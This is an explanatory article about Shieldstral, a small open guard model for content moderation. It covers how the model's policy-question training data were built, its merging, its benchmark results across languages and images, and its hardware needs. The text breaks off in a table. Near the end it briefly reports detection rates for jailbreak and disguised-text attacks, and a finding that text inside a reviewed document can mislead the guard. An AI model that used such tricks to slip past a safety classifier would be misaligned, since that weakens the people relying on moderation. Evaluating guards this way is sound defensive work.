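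On the model card, Mistral advises against putting two policies in one question. In Mistral's own test, Shieldstral scored a message that calls someone an idiot and threatens them 0.007 for hate speech, 0.998 for harassment and 0.798 for threats. If the deployer had asked about all three at once, a single high score would not have shown which rules the message broke. A deployer would need that information to hide insults but send threats to a human moderator.

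Mistral does not follow this advice strictly. The query about the crisis line joins two faults with "or", and for an overall verdict, Mistral suggests listing several categories in the Instruct field and asking whether the content is unsafe. A deployer could ask that broad question about every message and the specific questions only about flagged messages, but any violation that the broad question missed would not be checked further.

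Asking Shieldstral a separate question for each rule takes more computing because its format puts the Query before the Document. How the model processes the document depends on the question, so it has to process the document again for each new one. Pitis and colleagues' checker instead processes the content once and then applies every rule to the stored result. It checked 1,000 rules against about 4,000 tokens of content in 1.81 seconds on one high-end GPU.

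## How the model was trained to tell similar policies apart

Developers can download plenty of public data for training guard models, but the datasets use incompatible labels. Some mark each text only as safe or unsafe. Others sort texts into a dozen or more categories, whose names and boundaries vary between datasets. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) relabelled samples from nine of these datasets under one list of 15 categories. Three AI models from different companies first labelled each sample, and their labels matched on 20,133 of the 32,460 samples. On the other 12,327, or 38%, the labels differed on whether the content was unsafe or which categories it belonged to, so people decided.

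The labels within a single dataset can be doubtful too. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) asked people to relabel prompts from the widely used public dataset WildGuardMix that were difficult for a classifier. The new labels matched the old ones for only 72% of the prompts. The researchers deliberately chose hard cases, so the share of doubtful labels in the whole dataset is probably lower.

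If a developer converts all the training data to one list of categories, the guard learns that list. When Mo and colleagues tested the largest Qwen3Guard on their own 15 categories, it separated safe from unsafe content fairly well, with an F1 of 80.2%, but its average F1 for naming the right category was 26.6%. Fine-tuning on those categories raised that average to 70.5%, but Mistral wants to spare deployers this retraining.

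Mistral's researchers turned every label into a "yes" or "no" answer to a question. Each training sample contains one document, one question about it, and the answer. They assembled about 54.1 million samples: 45.2 million from public text datasets, 4.4 million that a language model generated, and 4.5 million with images. The same document can appear in many samples, so there are fewer distinct texts and images than samples.

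### One format for every dataset

The researchers designed a separate procedure for each dataset to turn its labels into questions. A hate-speech label becomes a question about hate speech, and a plain "unsafe" label becomes a question about whether the content is harmful. Labels that record whether a chatbot refused a request become questions about refusals.

The researchers also had a language model paraphrase the instructions, prepared several versions of each question, and drew from these at random for each sample. They varied the layout of conversations too. Some samples label the two speakers in brackets, while others use tags, Markdown or no labels. Deployers will write their policies differently, and a model trained on one phrasing might do well only on that phrasing.

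Guards do learn accidental patterns of this kind. *LPG* reports that existing guards rely on the order in which a prompt lists its policies, so its training corpus pairs each of about 40,000 examples with a freshly drawn list of policies. The benefit of varied wording is less clear. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, trained a guard for the gaming platform Roblox with and without varied templates. Using a single fixed template lowered F1 by 3.0 points on a test of harmless questions that sound dangerous, but raised it by 1.1 points on Roblox's own policies. The varied templates also changed the order of the label and the explanation in the guard's output, which has no equivalent in Shieldstral.

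The datasets' labels also differ in strictness, so the researchers wrote a level of strictness into each dataset's instruction. Jailbreak attempts and unsafe images got strict instructions, under which the model should flag even subtle harms. General safety, hate speech and toxicity data got moderate ones. Data about the quality of chatbot replies got lenient ones, under which only clearly harmful content counts as a violation. A rude remark can therefore be labeled a violation in one dataset and acceptable in another without contradiction.

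### The same text under different questions

Even with a shared format, the model could ignore the question if every harmful text came with "yes" and every harmless one with "no". It could answer correctly just by judging whether the text looked dangerous. The remedy is to train on contrastive pairs, which are two samples with the same text but different questions. Leiphone's *拆解 Mistral AI 新项目Shieldstral，看 3B 小模型如何重构 AI 安全审核范式*, a Chinese trade-press article, gives the example of a text about locking someone in a room. The answer is "yes" if the question is about unlawful detention and "no" if it is about physical injury.

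Mistral's researchers built such samples from the public text data. They paired each harmful text with a broad question about whether it was unsafe and a narrower one about its category. If the dataset recorded which group the text attacked, they added a question naming that group. For the "no" samples, they asked about categories missing from the text's label or about groups it did not target. They also asked whether safe texts were harmful.

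Any text breaks only a few of the rules, so this method produces far more "no" samples than "yes" samples. To balance the two, the researchers duplicated the "yes" samples and reworded the instruction and question in each copy.

However, a missing label is weak evidence that a harm is absent. Mo and colleagues found that 35% of the unsafe samples in their collection violated more than one category. If annotators recorded only the main harm in a text that is both an insult and a threat, the question about the other harm would be wrongly answered "no".

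To try to catch such errors, Mistral's researchers ran an open-source language model over the data and removed samples where its classification differed from the dataset's label, either on whether the content was unsafe or on a particular category. Mo and colleagues had people settle their disputed samples, but doing that for tens of millions of samples would be very expensive.

Deleting disputed samples probably also removed some correct labels, because the second model is most likely to be wrong on ambiguous or disguised content. A guard has the most to learn from these cases. The remaining data also reflect the second model's criteria for harm. *Shieldstral* does not give the number of samples removed. Mistral acknowledges on the model card that some noise and bias remained after the filtering.

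### Rewriting safe text to break one rule

Public datasets seldom distinguish between closely related harms, so the researchers had a language model write examples that do. They combined the categories of 11 existing taxonomies into a tree with 11 broad categories, such as violence or privacy, and 73 narrow ones. For each category, the language model received a harmless text, the category to target, and a sibling, which is a neighbouring category at the same level of the tree. In a single reply it produced three things:

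1. a new version of the text that breaks the target policy but not the sibling policy
2. a yes-or-no question about the target
3. a yes-or-no question about the sibling

Pairing the rewritten text with the question about the target makes a "yes" sample, and pairing it with the question about the sibling makes a "no" sample. In the published example, the text encourages a violent attack. One question is about physical violence, and the other is about a related harm that the text does not contain. Both questions are about harms, so the model cannot answer both correctly just by detecting that the text is harmful.

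A text that breaks a narrow policy also breaks the broader policies above it in the tree, so the researchers reused it as a "yes" sample for each of them. To generate chatbot replies, they showed the language model the user's message and had it rewrite only the reply.

The language model was prompted to vary its phrasing and ask from different angles, so these questions vary more than the prepared ones. It was also prompted to keep each text in its original language but write the questions in English. A deployer who writes policies in Korean may therefore benefit less from this part of the training.

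The "no" labels are correct only if the language model kept the sibling harm out of the text. This would be nearly impossible for some categories in the training tree, such as "Sexual Content" and "Sexual Explicit", because few texts could fit the second without fitting the first. The researchers required siblings not to overlap when they later designed categories for evaluation, but they set no such rule for the training tree.

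The pairs mostly teach the model which subject a rule is about. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) describes training data for a different skill that deployers also need. Each of its 1,908 groups keeps the image and risk category the same but includes one policy that blocks the image and another that allows it. A guard trained this way has to learn exactly what a particular rule covers, for example whether a ban on weapons includes a sword in a museum.

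### Making the most of scarce images

Public datasets of unsafe images are fewer and smaller than those of unsafe text, and they cover fewer kinds of harm. Because a language model cannot rewrite a photograph, the researchers kept the images unchanged and increased the number of questions about them. They used a language model to write roughly 2,000 questions from a fixed list of 14 visual subcategories covering sexual content, violence, hate and illegal content. These included reversed questions that ask whether an image is safe.

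Most everyday pictures are harmless, so the researchers added images from collections made for other purposes, such as object recognition. An ordinary street scene paired with a question about violence gives a training example with the answer "no". For harder cases, a language model paired images with questions about closely related harms. Leiphone gives the example of a heated argument in which nobody is hurt, paired with a question about physical injury.

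The researchers then used a reranker, a model that scores how well a picture and a piece of text match, to remove pairs in which the label or the question seemed wrong. They filtered the plentiful harmless images strictly and the rare violations more leniently, which kept more of the violations but probably left more wrong labels among them.

The image data vary more in wording than in policy. The model saw about 140 phrasings for each of 14 kinds of visual harm, whereas the generated text covers 73 narrow categories. A deployer with an unusual rule about images therefore relies more on the model applying what it learned from text.

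### LoRA and SLERP

For each sample, training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct answer. If the correct answer is "yes" and the model assigned it a probability of 90%, the penalty is about 0.11; at 10%, it is about 2.30. Training then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty.

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. Mistral used LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. A language model stores most of its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. In place of a matrix W, LoRA uses

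W + B × A

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it contains 9 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they contain 96,000 numbers between them, about 1% as many. The shared dimension, here 16, is called the rank, and Nandwana and colleagues used this value for Roblox's guard. After training, the developer can add B × A to W permanently, so the finished model is no larger or slower than before.

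LoRA and full fine-tuning produced similar F1 scores. Full fine-tuning scored 0.7 points higher on validation data from Aegis 2.0, a publicly available safety dataset, and 0.5 points lower on Mistral's own validation set of narrow policies. Mistral chose LoRA because it is cheaper to train.

The researchers trained two versions of the model this way, one on the public data alone and the other on both the public data and the generated text. They then merged both with Ministral-3B-Instruct, a general version of the same small model that Mistral had tuned to follow instructions. Merging combines the weights of trained models by arithmetic and needs no further training.

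The merging method, SLERP (spherical linear interpolation), comes from computer animation, where Ken Shoemake introduced it in 1985 for rotating objects smoothly. It treats each model's weights as an arrow in a space with a very large number of dimensions. For two arrows a and b with an angle θ between them, the merged arrow is

[sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] × a + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] × b

where t is the share given to b. Plain averaging tends to shorten the result. Two arrows of length 1 at a right angle have an average of length 0.71, whereas SLERP at t = 0.5 gives a length of 1. The difference shrinks as the angle does. The models Mistral merged are all variants of one small model, so plain averaging might have given a similar result.

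SLERP combines two models at a time, so merging three takes two steps. The final weights were 0.6 for the version trained with generated text, 0.3 for the version trained on public data alone and 0.1 for the instruction model. One way to reach these weights is to merge the first two models at a ratio of two to one, then merge the result with the instruction model at nine to one.

### What each stage contributed

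Mistral's researchers ran ablations, which are experiments that remove or add one part of a system to find out how much it matters. They compared versions of the model on a validation set of narrow policies, organised under a separate list of categories. The validation set pairs the same question with two texts, one that breaks the policy and one that breaks a sibling policy instead, whereas the training pairs keep the text the same and change the question.

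The published figures imply that about 63% of the examples are violations. The last two columns of the table give approximate counts per 1,000 examples, calculated from that share and the precision and recall.

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 | Violations caught, of 630 | False alarms, of 370 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Public data | 90.8% | 46.0% | 61.1% | 290 | 29 |
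| Public and generated data | 75.9% | 95.0% | 84.4% | 599 | 190 |
| Merged model | 92.0% | 85.7% | 88.7% | 540 | 47 |

The base model never predicted a violation. It is a very weak baseline, since Mistral had not yet trained it to answer questions of this kind. The instruction model would have been a more informative baseline, but *Shieldstral* does not report that model's score separately.

Trained on public data alone, the model was usually right when it flagged something, but it missed more than half of the violations. With the generated text added, the model caught nearly all of them, and F1 rose by 23.3 points.

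That rise exaggerates the improvement. A guard that answered "yes" to everything would score an F1 of about 77% on this set, well above the version with public data. The generated text also raised false alarms from about 29 to 190, or roughly half of the examples that should have passed. Those examples break a sibling policy, and the generated pairs were supposed to teach the model to tell them apart from real violations. The average of the share of violations caught and the share of other examples passed rises only from 69% to 72%.

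Merging raised that measure much more, to about 86%. The merged model had somewhat lower recall but three-quarters fewer false alarms. According to *Shieldstral*, the two versions had learned complementary features. Part of the gain could also come from balancing a version that answered "no" too often with one that answered "yes" too often. A deployer can do something similar by moving the threshold, but the researchers did not publish results for the separate versions at other thresholds.

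Merging also limited the drop in F1 on Aegis 2.0, where the version with public data scored 88.5%, the version with generated text 87.1% and the merged model 88.0%. The instruction model's contribution is harder to isolate because the researchers did not report a merge of those two versions without it. Adding it at a weight of 0.1 raised F1 on the narrow policies by 4.2 points for the version with public data, but by only 0.2 points for the version with generated text.

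The same language models wrote this validation set and the generated training text, so familiarity with their style may have raised the scores of the two versions trained on that text. The finished model scored 91.3% on a separate test set written by other language models, so style is unlikely to explain most of its performance. But Mistral did not publish the earlier versions' scores on that test, so estimates of how much each step helped come only from the validation set.

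Nandwana and colleagues at Roblox found that leaving generated data out of training cut their guard's F1 on Roblox's policies from 79.6% to 20.3%, on a test that people wrote and policy experts labelled. They had generated the data from Roblox's own policy document, so the result is good evidence that generated text can teach a known set of narrow rules, but weaker evidence that it prepares a guard for rules it has never seen.

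The merged model's precision of 92.0% would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, where violations are much rarer. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports a precision of 7% for Shieldstral on random social media posts.

The researchers did not train a version on the generated texts without the matching "no" questions, so the gain could come from the pairs or from having more examples of unusual harms. They also did not separately test the effects of the label filter, the varied wording or any part of the image data.

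The omission of the strictness instruction matters most to deployers, because Mistral recommends it for adjusting the guard. In the training data as described, each dataset has its own level of strictness. The model could therefore have learned to recognise jailbreak data by its style and be strict with it, while largely ignoring the word "strict". To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to show the model the same borderline text under strict and lenient instructions, with different correct answers.

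*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) had already introduced a benchmark for testing moderation models under different levels of strictness. People graded about 4,000 prompts and replies on five levels of severity, and the researchers then moved the line between safe and unsafe to create a strict, a moderate and a loose standard. Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts was 19.2% lower under the loose standard than under the strict one, even with a separate threshold chosen for each. GPT-5 received the standard in its instructions, as Shieldstral does, and still scored more than 8% lower under its worst standard than under its best. Until someone runs Shieldstral on a test of this kind, deployers should check on their own borderline examples that changing "strict" to "lenient" changes the scores.

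## How well it classifies text, images and unfamiliar policies

Mistral compared Shieldstral with other open guard models on 16 public benchmarks and on its own test of unfamiliar policies. Shieldstral had the highest average on images and tied with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard on text. It came second to gpt-oss-safeguard at recognising refusals and third at applying unfamiliar policies.

| Task | Tests | Shieldstral, F1 (%) | Best other guard, F1 (%) |
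|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 18 test sets | 84.9 | 84.9 (gpt-oss-safeguard) |
| Refusals | 3 test sets | 91.5 | 93.7 (gpt-oss-safeguard) |
| Images | 3 test sets | 83.8 | 77.6 (OmniGuard) |
| Unfamiliar policies | 52 narrow categories | 91.3 | 94.1 (gpt-oss-safeguard) |

The refusal figures are plain averages of the three scores on Mistral's model card.

### Text and refusals

The text comparison uses 13 benchmarks, five of which have separate test sets for prompts and replies. Behind the two leaders, Qwen3Guard averaged 84.0%, Nemotron 3.5 83.3% and Llama Guard 4 69.1%, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*. Google's ShieldGemma came last with 54.7%. The table gives F1 on eight of the test sets.

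| Test set | What it contains | Shieldstral | gpt-oss-safeguard | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, prompts | Human-written and synthetic requests, some of them adversarial | 88.1 | 87.3 | 88.2 |
| ToxicChat, prompts | Messages from users of a public chatbot | 84.1 | 79.8 | 75.6 |
| HarmBench, prompts | Requests for harmful behaviour | 99.4 | 94.5 | 99.3 |
| BeaverTails, replies | Question-and-answer pairs that people labelled for safety | 85.0 | 83.8 | 85.9 |
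| XSTest, replies | Replies to harmful questions and to harmless ones that sound dangerous | 93.5 | 93.8 | 92.9 |
| Aegis 2.0, replies | Replies labelled under NVIDIA's list of harms | 87.2 | 75.2 | 86.2 |
| PolyGuard, prompts | Requests in 17 languages | 84.6 | 83.0 | 84.3 |
| RTP-LX, prompts | Toxic prompts in 28 languages | 70.3 | 83.9 | 67.3 |

ToxicChat is the closest of these to ordinary traffic. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that the testing company Artificial Analysis ran with NVIDIA before Shieldstral's release, describes ToxicChat as real messages to a chatbot demo, about 7% of them toxic. HarmBench is much less like real use because all its prompts ask for something harmful. A guard that flagged everything would score 100%, so Shieldstral's 99.4% doesn't show how often it flags harmless prompts.

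Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard tie overall, but their scores on individual test sets differ widely. Of the 15 text test sets in the model card, gpt-oss-safeguard scores higher on eight and Shieldstral on seven. Shieldstral leads by 12.0 points on Aegis 2.0 replies and trails by 13.6 on RTP-LX prompts. It averages 86.8% on the eleven English sets, compared with 85.2% for gpt-oss-safeguard, but only 81.7% on the four multilingual sets, compared with 85.4%. A deployer would therefore have reason to prefer Shieldstral for users who write in English, but not for users in dozens of languages.

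Small gaps in the averages mean little, because the scores also depend on how the tester sets up each guard. Mistral scored Qwen3Guard with its "controversial" label counted as unsafe and again as safe, then averaged the results, whereas a deployer would pick one. In *SingGuard*'s tests on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, the same Qwen3Guard model scored 68.0% when "controversial" counted as unsafe and 79.6% when it counted as safe. That choice could easily matter more than the 0.9-point gap between Shieldstral's average and Qwen3Guard's. Similarly, gpt-oss-safeguard's score depends on the policy the tester writes for it, which may partly explain its poor result on Aegis 2.0 replies.

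Mistral also describes Shieldstral's score as calibrated, which would mean that about nine in ten documents scoring near 0.9 are violations. The published comparisons cannot confirm this because they use a single threshold of 0.5, so scores of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same.

Three of the text benchmarks also test whether a guard can tell that a chatbot declined a request. Shieldstral scored lower than gpt-oss-safeguard on all three, with 90.3% against 93.9% on WildGuardTest, 94.6% against 94.9% on XSTest and 89.5% against 92.3% on PolyGuard. It scored slightly higher than Qwen3Guard on each. Either Shieldstral or gpt-oss-safeguard would give a deployer a usable count of refusals.

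### "Up to 7x its size"

Mistral says in one part of its announcement that Shieldstral matches models up to seven times its size, and in another that it outperforms them. Only gpt-oss-safeguard is close to that size. It has 20 billion parameters, which is 6.7 times the 3 billion in Shieldstral's name, or 5.3 times the 3.8 billion listed in Mistral's documentation.

It is fair to say that Shieldstral matches gpt-oss-safeguard on the text average, but not that it outperforms it. gpt-oss-safeguard did better on refusals and unfamiliar policies, and the two can't be compared on images because gpt-oss-safeguard does not take them. Shieldstral clearly outperformed Llama Guard 4, which is about three times its size at 12 billion parameters.

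The total number of parameters also overstates how much computing gpt-oss-safeguard needs for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only a fraction of its parameters for any one token, whereas Shieldstral uses all of its parameters. The gap in computing per token is therefore much smaller than seven to one.

Shieldstral saves more by skipping the reasoning that gpt-oss-safeguard writes before each verdict. Mistral set gpt-oss-safeguard to high reasoning effort. Even among guards that give short answers, size does not reliably predict speed. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) timed 15 guards on single requests. Median times were 14.7 milliseconds for Shieldstral, 54.9 for Nemotron 3.5, which is about the same size, and 152.7 for Qwen3Guard-8B. The guards ran through different serving set-ups, so not all of the difference comes from the models.

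### Images

Shieldstral's lead is largest on images. On VLGuard, a set of 1,000 pictures with text, it scored 97.7%, against 88.5% for OmniGuard. On UnsafeBench, which has about 2,000 real and AI-generated images covering many kinds of harm, it scored 81.8% against 72.6%.

The third benchmark comes from the developers of LlavaGuard, a guard model for images. LlavaGuard scored 81.4%, Shieldstral 72.0% and OmniGuard 71.7%. Mistral left out some test images that were no longer available.

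LlavaGuard had an advantage on this benchmark. According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), its developers trained and tested it under their own single list of harms. It scored only 69.5% and 63.9% on the other two benchmarks. Its win is therefore better evidence that guards do well on tests whose definitions they have learned than that LlavaGuard is the better model. A deployer whose image rules resemble LlavaGuard's list might still prefer it.

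Mistral claims a new state of the art in multimodal moderation, but its comparison leaves out some strong rivals, including GuardReasoner-VL, a 2025 guard model that reasons before it answers. *SingGuard* reports that GuardReasoner-VL scored 84.2% on UnsafeBench, above Shieldstral's 81.8%, and 90.3% on VLGuard, well below Shieldstral's 97.7%. The largest SingGuard model scored 78.8% on UnsafeBench and 95.1% on VLGuard.

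Scores from different laboratories are only roughly comparable, however. Llama Guard 4 scored 30.8% on UnsafeBench in Mistral's test and 48.5% in Ant Group's. Since the same model's scores can differ by nearly 18 points, a gap of two or three points between models tested by different teams does not show which is better. Shieldstral is among the best open image guards, but the evidence does not show that it is the best.

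All three image benchmarks also hold the standard of harm fixed, and Mistral's test of unfamiliar policies contains only text. Shieldstral's image scores are therefore weak evidence of how well it would follow a deployer's own rule about pictures. *PolicyShiftGuard* describes training data and a benchmark that both pair each image with conflicting policies. Part of the benchmark uses policy definitions that the paper's own guard models were not trained on.

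### Policies the model had not seen

To test Shieldstral on unfamiliar policies, Mistral's researchers drew up a new list of 52 narrow categories, such as doxxing, poaching and voter suppression. They grouped these into 26 middle-level and 12 broad categories and wrote one fixed question for each category at all three levels.

As in the validation set, a language model wrote the texts in pairs. In one example, it rewrote a harmless question about whether people can control gravity with their minds into two versions, one describing physical violence and the other a kidnapping. For both, the guard is asked, "Does this text describe any form of deliberate physical harm?" It should answer "yes" for the first and "no" for the second. A separate language model checked each text's label, and the researchers discarded texts that failed this check.

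A guard that only detects harm in general cannot pass this test, because the "no" texts are harmful too. If 50 texts break the policy in question and another 50 break a neighbouring one, a perfect detector of harmful content flags all 100, which gives it 100% recall, 50% precision and an F1 of 66.7%. Qwen3Guard's results in *Shieldstral* are close to that, with 62.6% on physical harm, 66.2% on sexual abuse, and 67.5% on hate and harassment. The Shieldstral model scored 90.0%, 85.7% and 93.4% on the same three categories.

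Shieldstral's overall F1 was 91.3%, behind gpt-oss-safeguard at 94.1% and Nemotron 3.5 at 91.8%. Both of those models reasoned at length before answering, while Shieldstral answered immediately. Nemotron 3.5 is nearly as small as Shieldstral, which suggests that reasoning can make up for a model's small size on this kind of task.

ShieldGemma, a 2024 model that also answers without reasoning, came last on the standard text benchmarks but beat Shieldstral on at least five of the 12 broad categories in the detailed results, including health harm (91.6% to 85.1%) and political harm (93.0% to 90.6%). These results suggest that following a narrow question is a different skill from recognising harm in general. ShieldGemma already had much of the first skill, while Shieldstral is unusual in doing well at both.

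The test on unfamiliar policies mostly measures whether the model can apply new boundaries to familiar subjects. None of the 52 narrow test categories exactly matches a training category, but 10 of the 12 broad ones have a rough counterpart in the training data. For weapons, for example, the training categories were "Guns and Illegal Weapons" and "Indiscriminate Weapons", while the test categories are "Conventional Weapons" and "WMDs".

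That skill may not extend to very different rules. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding safety policies to a small guard model's training data raised its score from 64.8 to 70.3 on the benchmark the policies came from, but only slightly on two others. This result is a reason for caution about Shieldstral, although the experiment used a different model and training method.

Shieldstral also did worse on some middle-level questions than on the narrower ones beneath them. It scored 92.2% on espionage and 95.3% on terrorism, but only 74.4% on "state security", which includes both. It scored 90.8% on genocide and 91.9% on violent threats, but 72.6% on "mass violence", which also includes both.

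Some of these errors may come from how the categories are defined. A threat against one person is not obviously mass violence, so "no" would be a sensible answer even though the test counts it as wrong. Either way, it is safer for a deployer to name the exact behaviour in the question than to rely on the model to apply a broad term correctly.

The test leaves out much of what deployers put in their policies:

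- Company-specific rules. Every category is a recognised kind of harm. None resembles a shop's ban on discussing competitors or a game forum's ban on posts about cheating.
- Exceptions. Each question asks about one harm, with no clause that permits it in certain circumstances.
- Long policies. The guard gets a one-sentence question, not a page of definitions and examples.
- Degrees of severity. The researchers deliberately separated categories by type of harm and not by how serious it is, so the test cannot show whether the model would allow mild insults and block severe ones.

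Discarding disputed texts also makes the test easier than real moderation, where borderline cases cause many of the disagreements.

Earlier work gives some reason to expect uneven results on specialised rules. *GuardSet-X* (2025) tested 19 guard models on policies from several domains and found that each model tended to do well in some domains and poorly in others, so a guard's overall average may not hold in a particular field such as finance or medicine. The harder tests of changing rules and exceptions in SingGuard and SafePyramid also produced scores much lower than 91%, but neither included Shieldstral.

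### Languages, long documents and disguised text

Shieldstral's scores on prompts fall sharply in some languages. The table combines the PolyGuard and RTP-LX results in *Shieldstral*.

| Language of the prompt | Shieldstral, F1 (%) | gpt-oss-safeguard, F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 91.4 | 87.7 |
| Spanish | 86.8 | 87.2 |
| French | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| Chinese | 83.5 | 87.4 |
| Korean | 81.2 | 85.3 |
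| Arabic | 77.9 | 83.9 |
| Indonesian | 55.5 | 78.5 |

Shieldstral tied for first place in English but scored lower than gpt-oss-safeguard in every other language in the table. The gap is small in Spanish and French, and large in Indonesian. The Arabic result is more troubling than the Indonesian one for a deployer who relies on Mistral's list of twelve languages for the model, because the list includes Arabic but not Indonesian. On the remaining languages, which the researchers grouped as "others", Shieldstral scored 68.7% and gpt-oss-safeguard 82.3%.

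Part of the Indonesian gap comes from the choice of benchmark. PolyGuard does not include Indonesian, so the Indonesian score comes from RTP-LX alone, which is harder for many guards. In *SingGuard*'s tests, Qwen3Guard at its looser setting scored 84.1% on PolyGuard prompts but 52.0% on RTP-LX prompts. Several guards in those tests had high precision but low recall outside English.

Shieldstral appears far better at judging replies, scoring 87.1% in Arabic and 94.1% in Indonesian. However, only 26 of the 999 replies in the English part of RTP-LX that Oblakov and colleagues used were harmless, so a guard that flagged every reply would have an F1 of about 99%. If the Indonesian replies have a similar mix, the 94.1% score shows that Shieldstral catches toxic replies but gives almost no evidence of whether it leaves harmless ones alone.

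Mistral warns that the model can also be less reliable on very long documents, but does not say by how much. The benchmarks consist mainly of short prompts and replies, so their scores are a poor guide to how well the model would classify a 20,000-token report, even though that length is within the range Mistral trained on. Mistral says it is still working on both long documents and language coverage.

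The model card includes the same warning about disguised or encoded text. Oblakov and colleagues measured the effect of disguising text in Russian, which Shieldstral supports. Shieldstral missed 13% of harmful requests in plain Russian and 24% of disguised ones, and its false alarm rate on harmless requests rose from 4% to 8% when they were disguised. Qwen3Guard-8B missed fewer harmful requests, with its miss rate rising from 8% to 15%.

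F1 alone would lead to the opposite conclusion because it depends on how common violations are. Shieldstral's F1 rose from 72% on the plain requests to 82% on the disguised ones, but harmful requests made up about 8% of the plain set and 43% of the disguised set.

Shieldstral caught 61% of a set of attacks meant to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The best guard in the comparison, the larger of two YuFeng-XGuard models, caught 95%. Mistral's test of unfamiliar policies excludes such attacks, leaving them to the public benchmarks. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) found that text inside the document under review can often mislead Shieldstral, a weakness for which Mistral reports no test.

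### Tests by others

Oblakov and colleagues at HiveTraceLab, which makes a rival guard, ran the broadest outside comparison, testing 35 open guards on 19 groups of benchmarks. Shieldstral came fourth overall, behind an 8-billion-parameter YuFeng-XGuard model, a small SingGuard model and HiveTraceLab's own guard. HiveTraceLab's guard had an advantage because the researchers had used three of the 19 groups, all private test sets, while developing it. They also showed each guard the reply without the user's question, so their results may understate how well Shieldstral classifies replies when it sees the full exchange.

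Some of Mistral's figures are close to those from outside testing. On Aegis 2.0 prompts, Shieldstral scored 85% in the outside test and 86.2% in Mistral's. On ToxicChat, it scored only 61% in the outside test, against 84.1% in Mistral's. The other guards also scored lower on ToxicChat in the outside test than in Mistral's: Qwen3Guard-8B scored 58% against 75.6%, Nemotron 3.5 scored 49% against 72.2%, and Llama Guard 4 scored 26% against 51.0%. Oblakov and colleagues used 5,083 ToxicChat messages and Mistral used 2,853, and the share of toxic messages probably differed too.

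Shieldstral still had the highest ToxicChat score of the 15 guards that the researchers compared in detail, so their results support Mistral's ranking on this benchmark but not the score it reported. The ranking can help a deployer choose a guard, but the absolute scores do not predict how many mistakes it will make.

A guard can perform much worse on unfamiliar data. The researchers' own guard wrongly flagged 4.3% of safe replies in one of the test sets they had used during development, but 40 of 71 (56%) in a set they had kept aside until the model was final. The second set consisted of role-play answers to jailbreak attempts, a style the guard had probably seen little of in training. Mistral kept its test samples out of training, which prevents the model from memorising the answers, but samples from a familiar dataset can still be much easier than a deployer's own traffic.

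Smaller guards have also caught up with Shieldstral on some tasks. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) presents a 0.8-billion-parameter model that averages 83.6% on six English test sets of replies, against 82.5% for Shieldstral. The smaller model scores each token as the chatbot writes it, so it can stop a harmful reply partway through. But it was trained on a fixed set of 46 policies, so it does not replace a guard that takes the deployer's own rules.

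Lenin and colleagues also found that the first version of their guard had learned to classify the user's prompt and largely ignore the reply. When given pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, it classified both correctly in only 13.9% of the pairs, although it averaged 72.8% on the six benchmarks. Ordinary benchmarks can miss this flaw because, in many test sets, harmful replies mostly follow harmful prompts.

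Shieldstral may be less prone to this shortcut because, in some of its training samples, a language model rewrote only the reply. The published benchmark scores don't show whether it is. A deployer could check by writing a safe and an unsafe answer to each of a few dozen sensitive questions and comparing the scores Shieldstral gives the two answers.

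## What it takes to run the guard on one's own hardware

Mistral publishes only Shieldstral's weights, so deployers need their own hardware to run the model. Mistral says one NVIDIA graphics card (GPU) with 16 GB of memory is enough. On the model card, it recommends running the guard with vLLM, an open-source program that loads a model onto a GPU and answers requests from other software.

### Memory for the weights and the input

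Mistral released the weights in BF16, a number format that takes 2 bytes per weight, so the model's 3.8 billion weights take up 7.6 GB. Metabaron6's conversion for another program, llama.cpp, is about that size. *Shieldstral 1.0 3B GGUF* lists 6.87 GB for the language model and 0.85 GB for the image encoder.

The rest of the card holds working memory for the input. As the model reads, each layer computes a key and a value for every token, two lists of numbers that later tokens draw on. vLLM stores these lists in what engineers call the KV cache. *Ministral 3* (2026), the paper on the model family that Shieldstral comes from, gives the 3B model 26 layers, each with 8 parallel sets of keys and values, known as heads. ApX, a website that lists model specifications, puts the size of each head at 128 numbers. One token therefore needs

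26 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 106,496 bytes

or about 0.1 MB. An input of 32,768 tokens, the longest that Mistral recommends, needs 3.5 GB. With the weights, that makes about 11.2 GB, which leaves nearly 5 GB of a 16 GB card for vLLM's own overhead and for other requests. A typical check of 500 tokens needs only 53 MB, so the card can work on dozens of them at once.

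This works only if the deployer limits the input length. According to Mistral AI's *Ministral 3 3B Base 2512*, vLLM allows inputs of 262,144 tokens by default for the base model, and a single input of that length would need 28 GB of memory. Mistral's launch command for Shieldstral sets the limit to 32,768. The model also saves memory by having only 8 heads that store information, compared with 32 that look it up. With 32 of each, an input of 32,768 tokens would take 14 GB and would not fit beside the weights.

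### Smaller versions for laptops and phones

Developers can shrink a model by quantisation, which rounds each weight so it takes fewer bits. Several have done this for Shieldstral. *Shieldstral-1.0-3B-INT4*, by sahilchachra, is a 4-bit version for Macs, with an 8-bit one alongside it. The litert-community group on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, converted Shieldstral for phones. Montevive's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B ONNX* runs in a web browser.

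| Version | File size | Images | Measured effect on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 7.7 GB | Yes | – |
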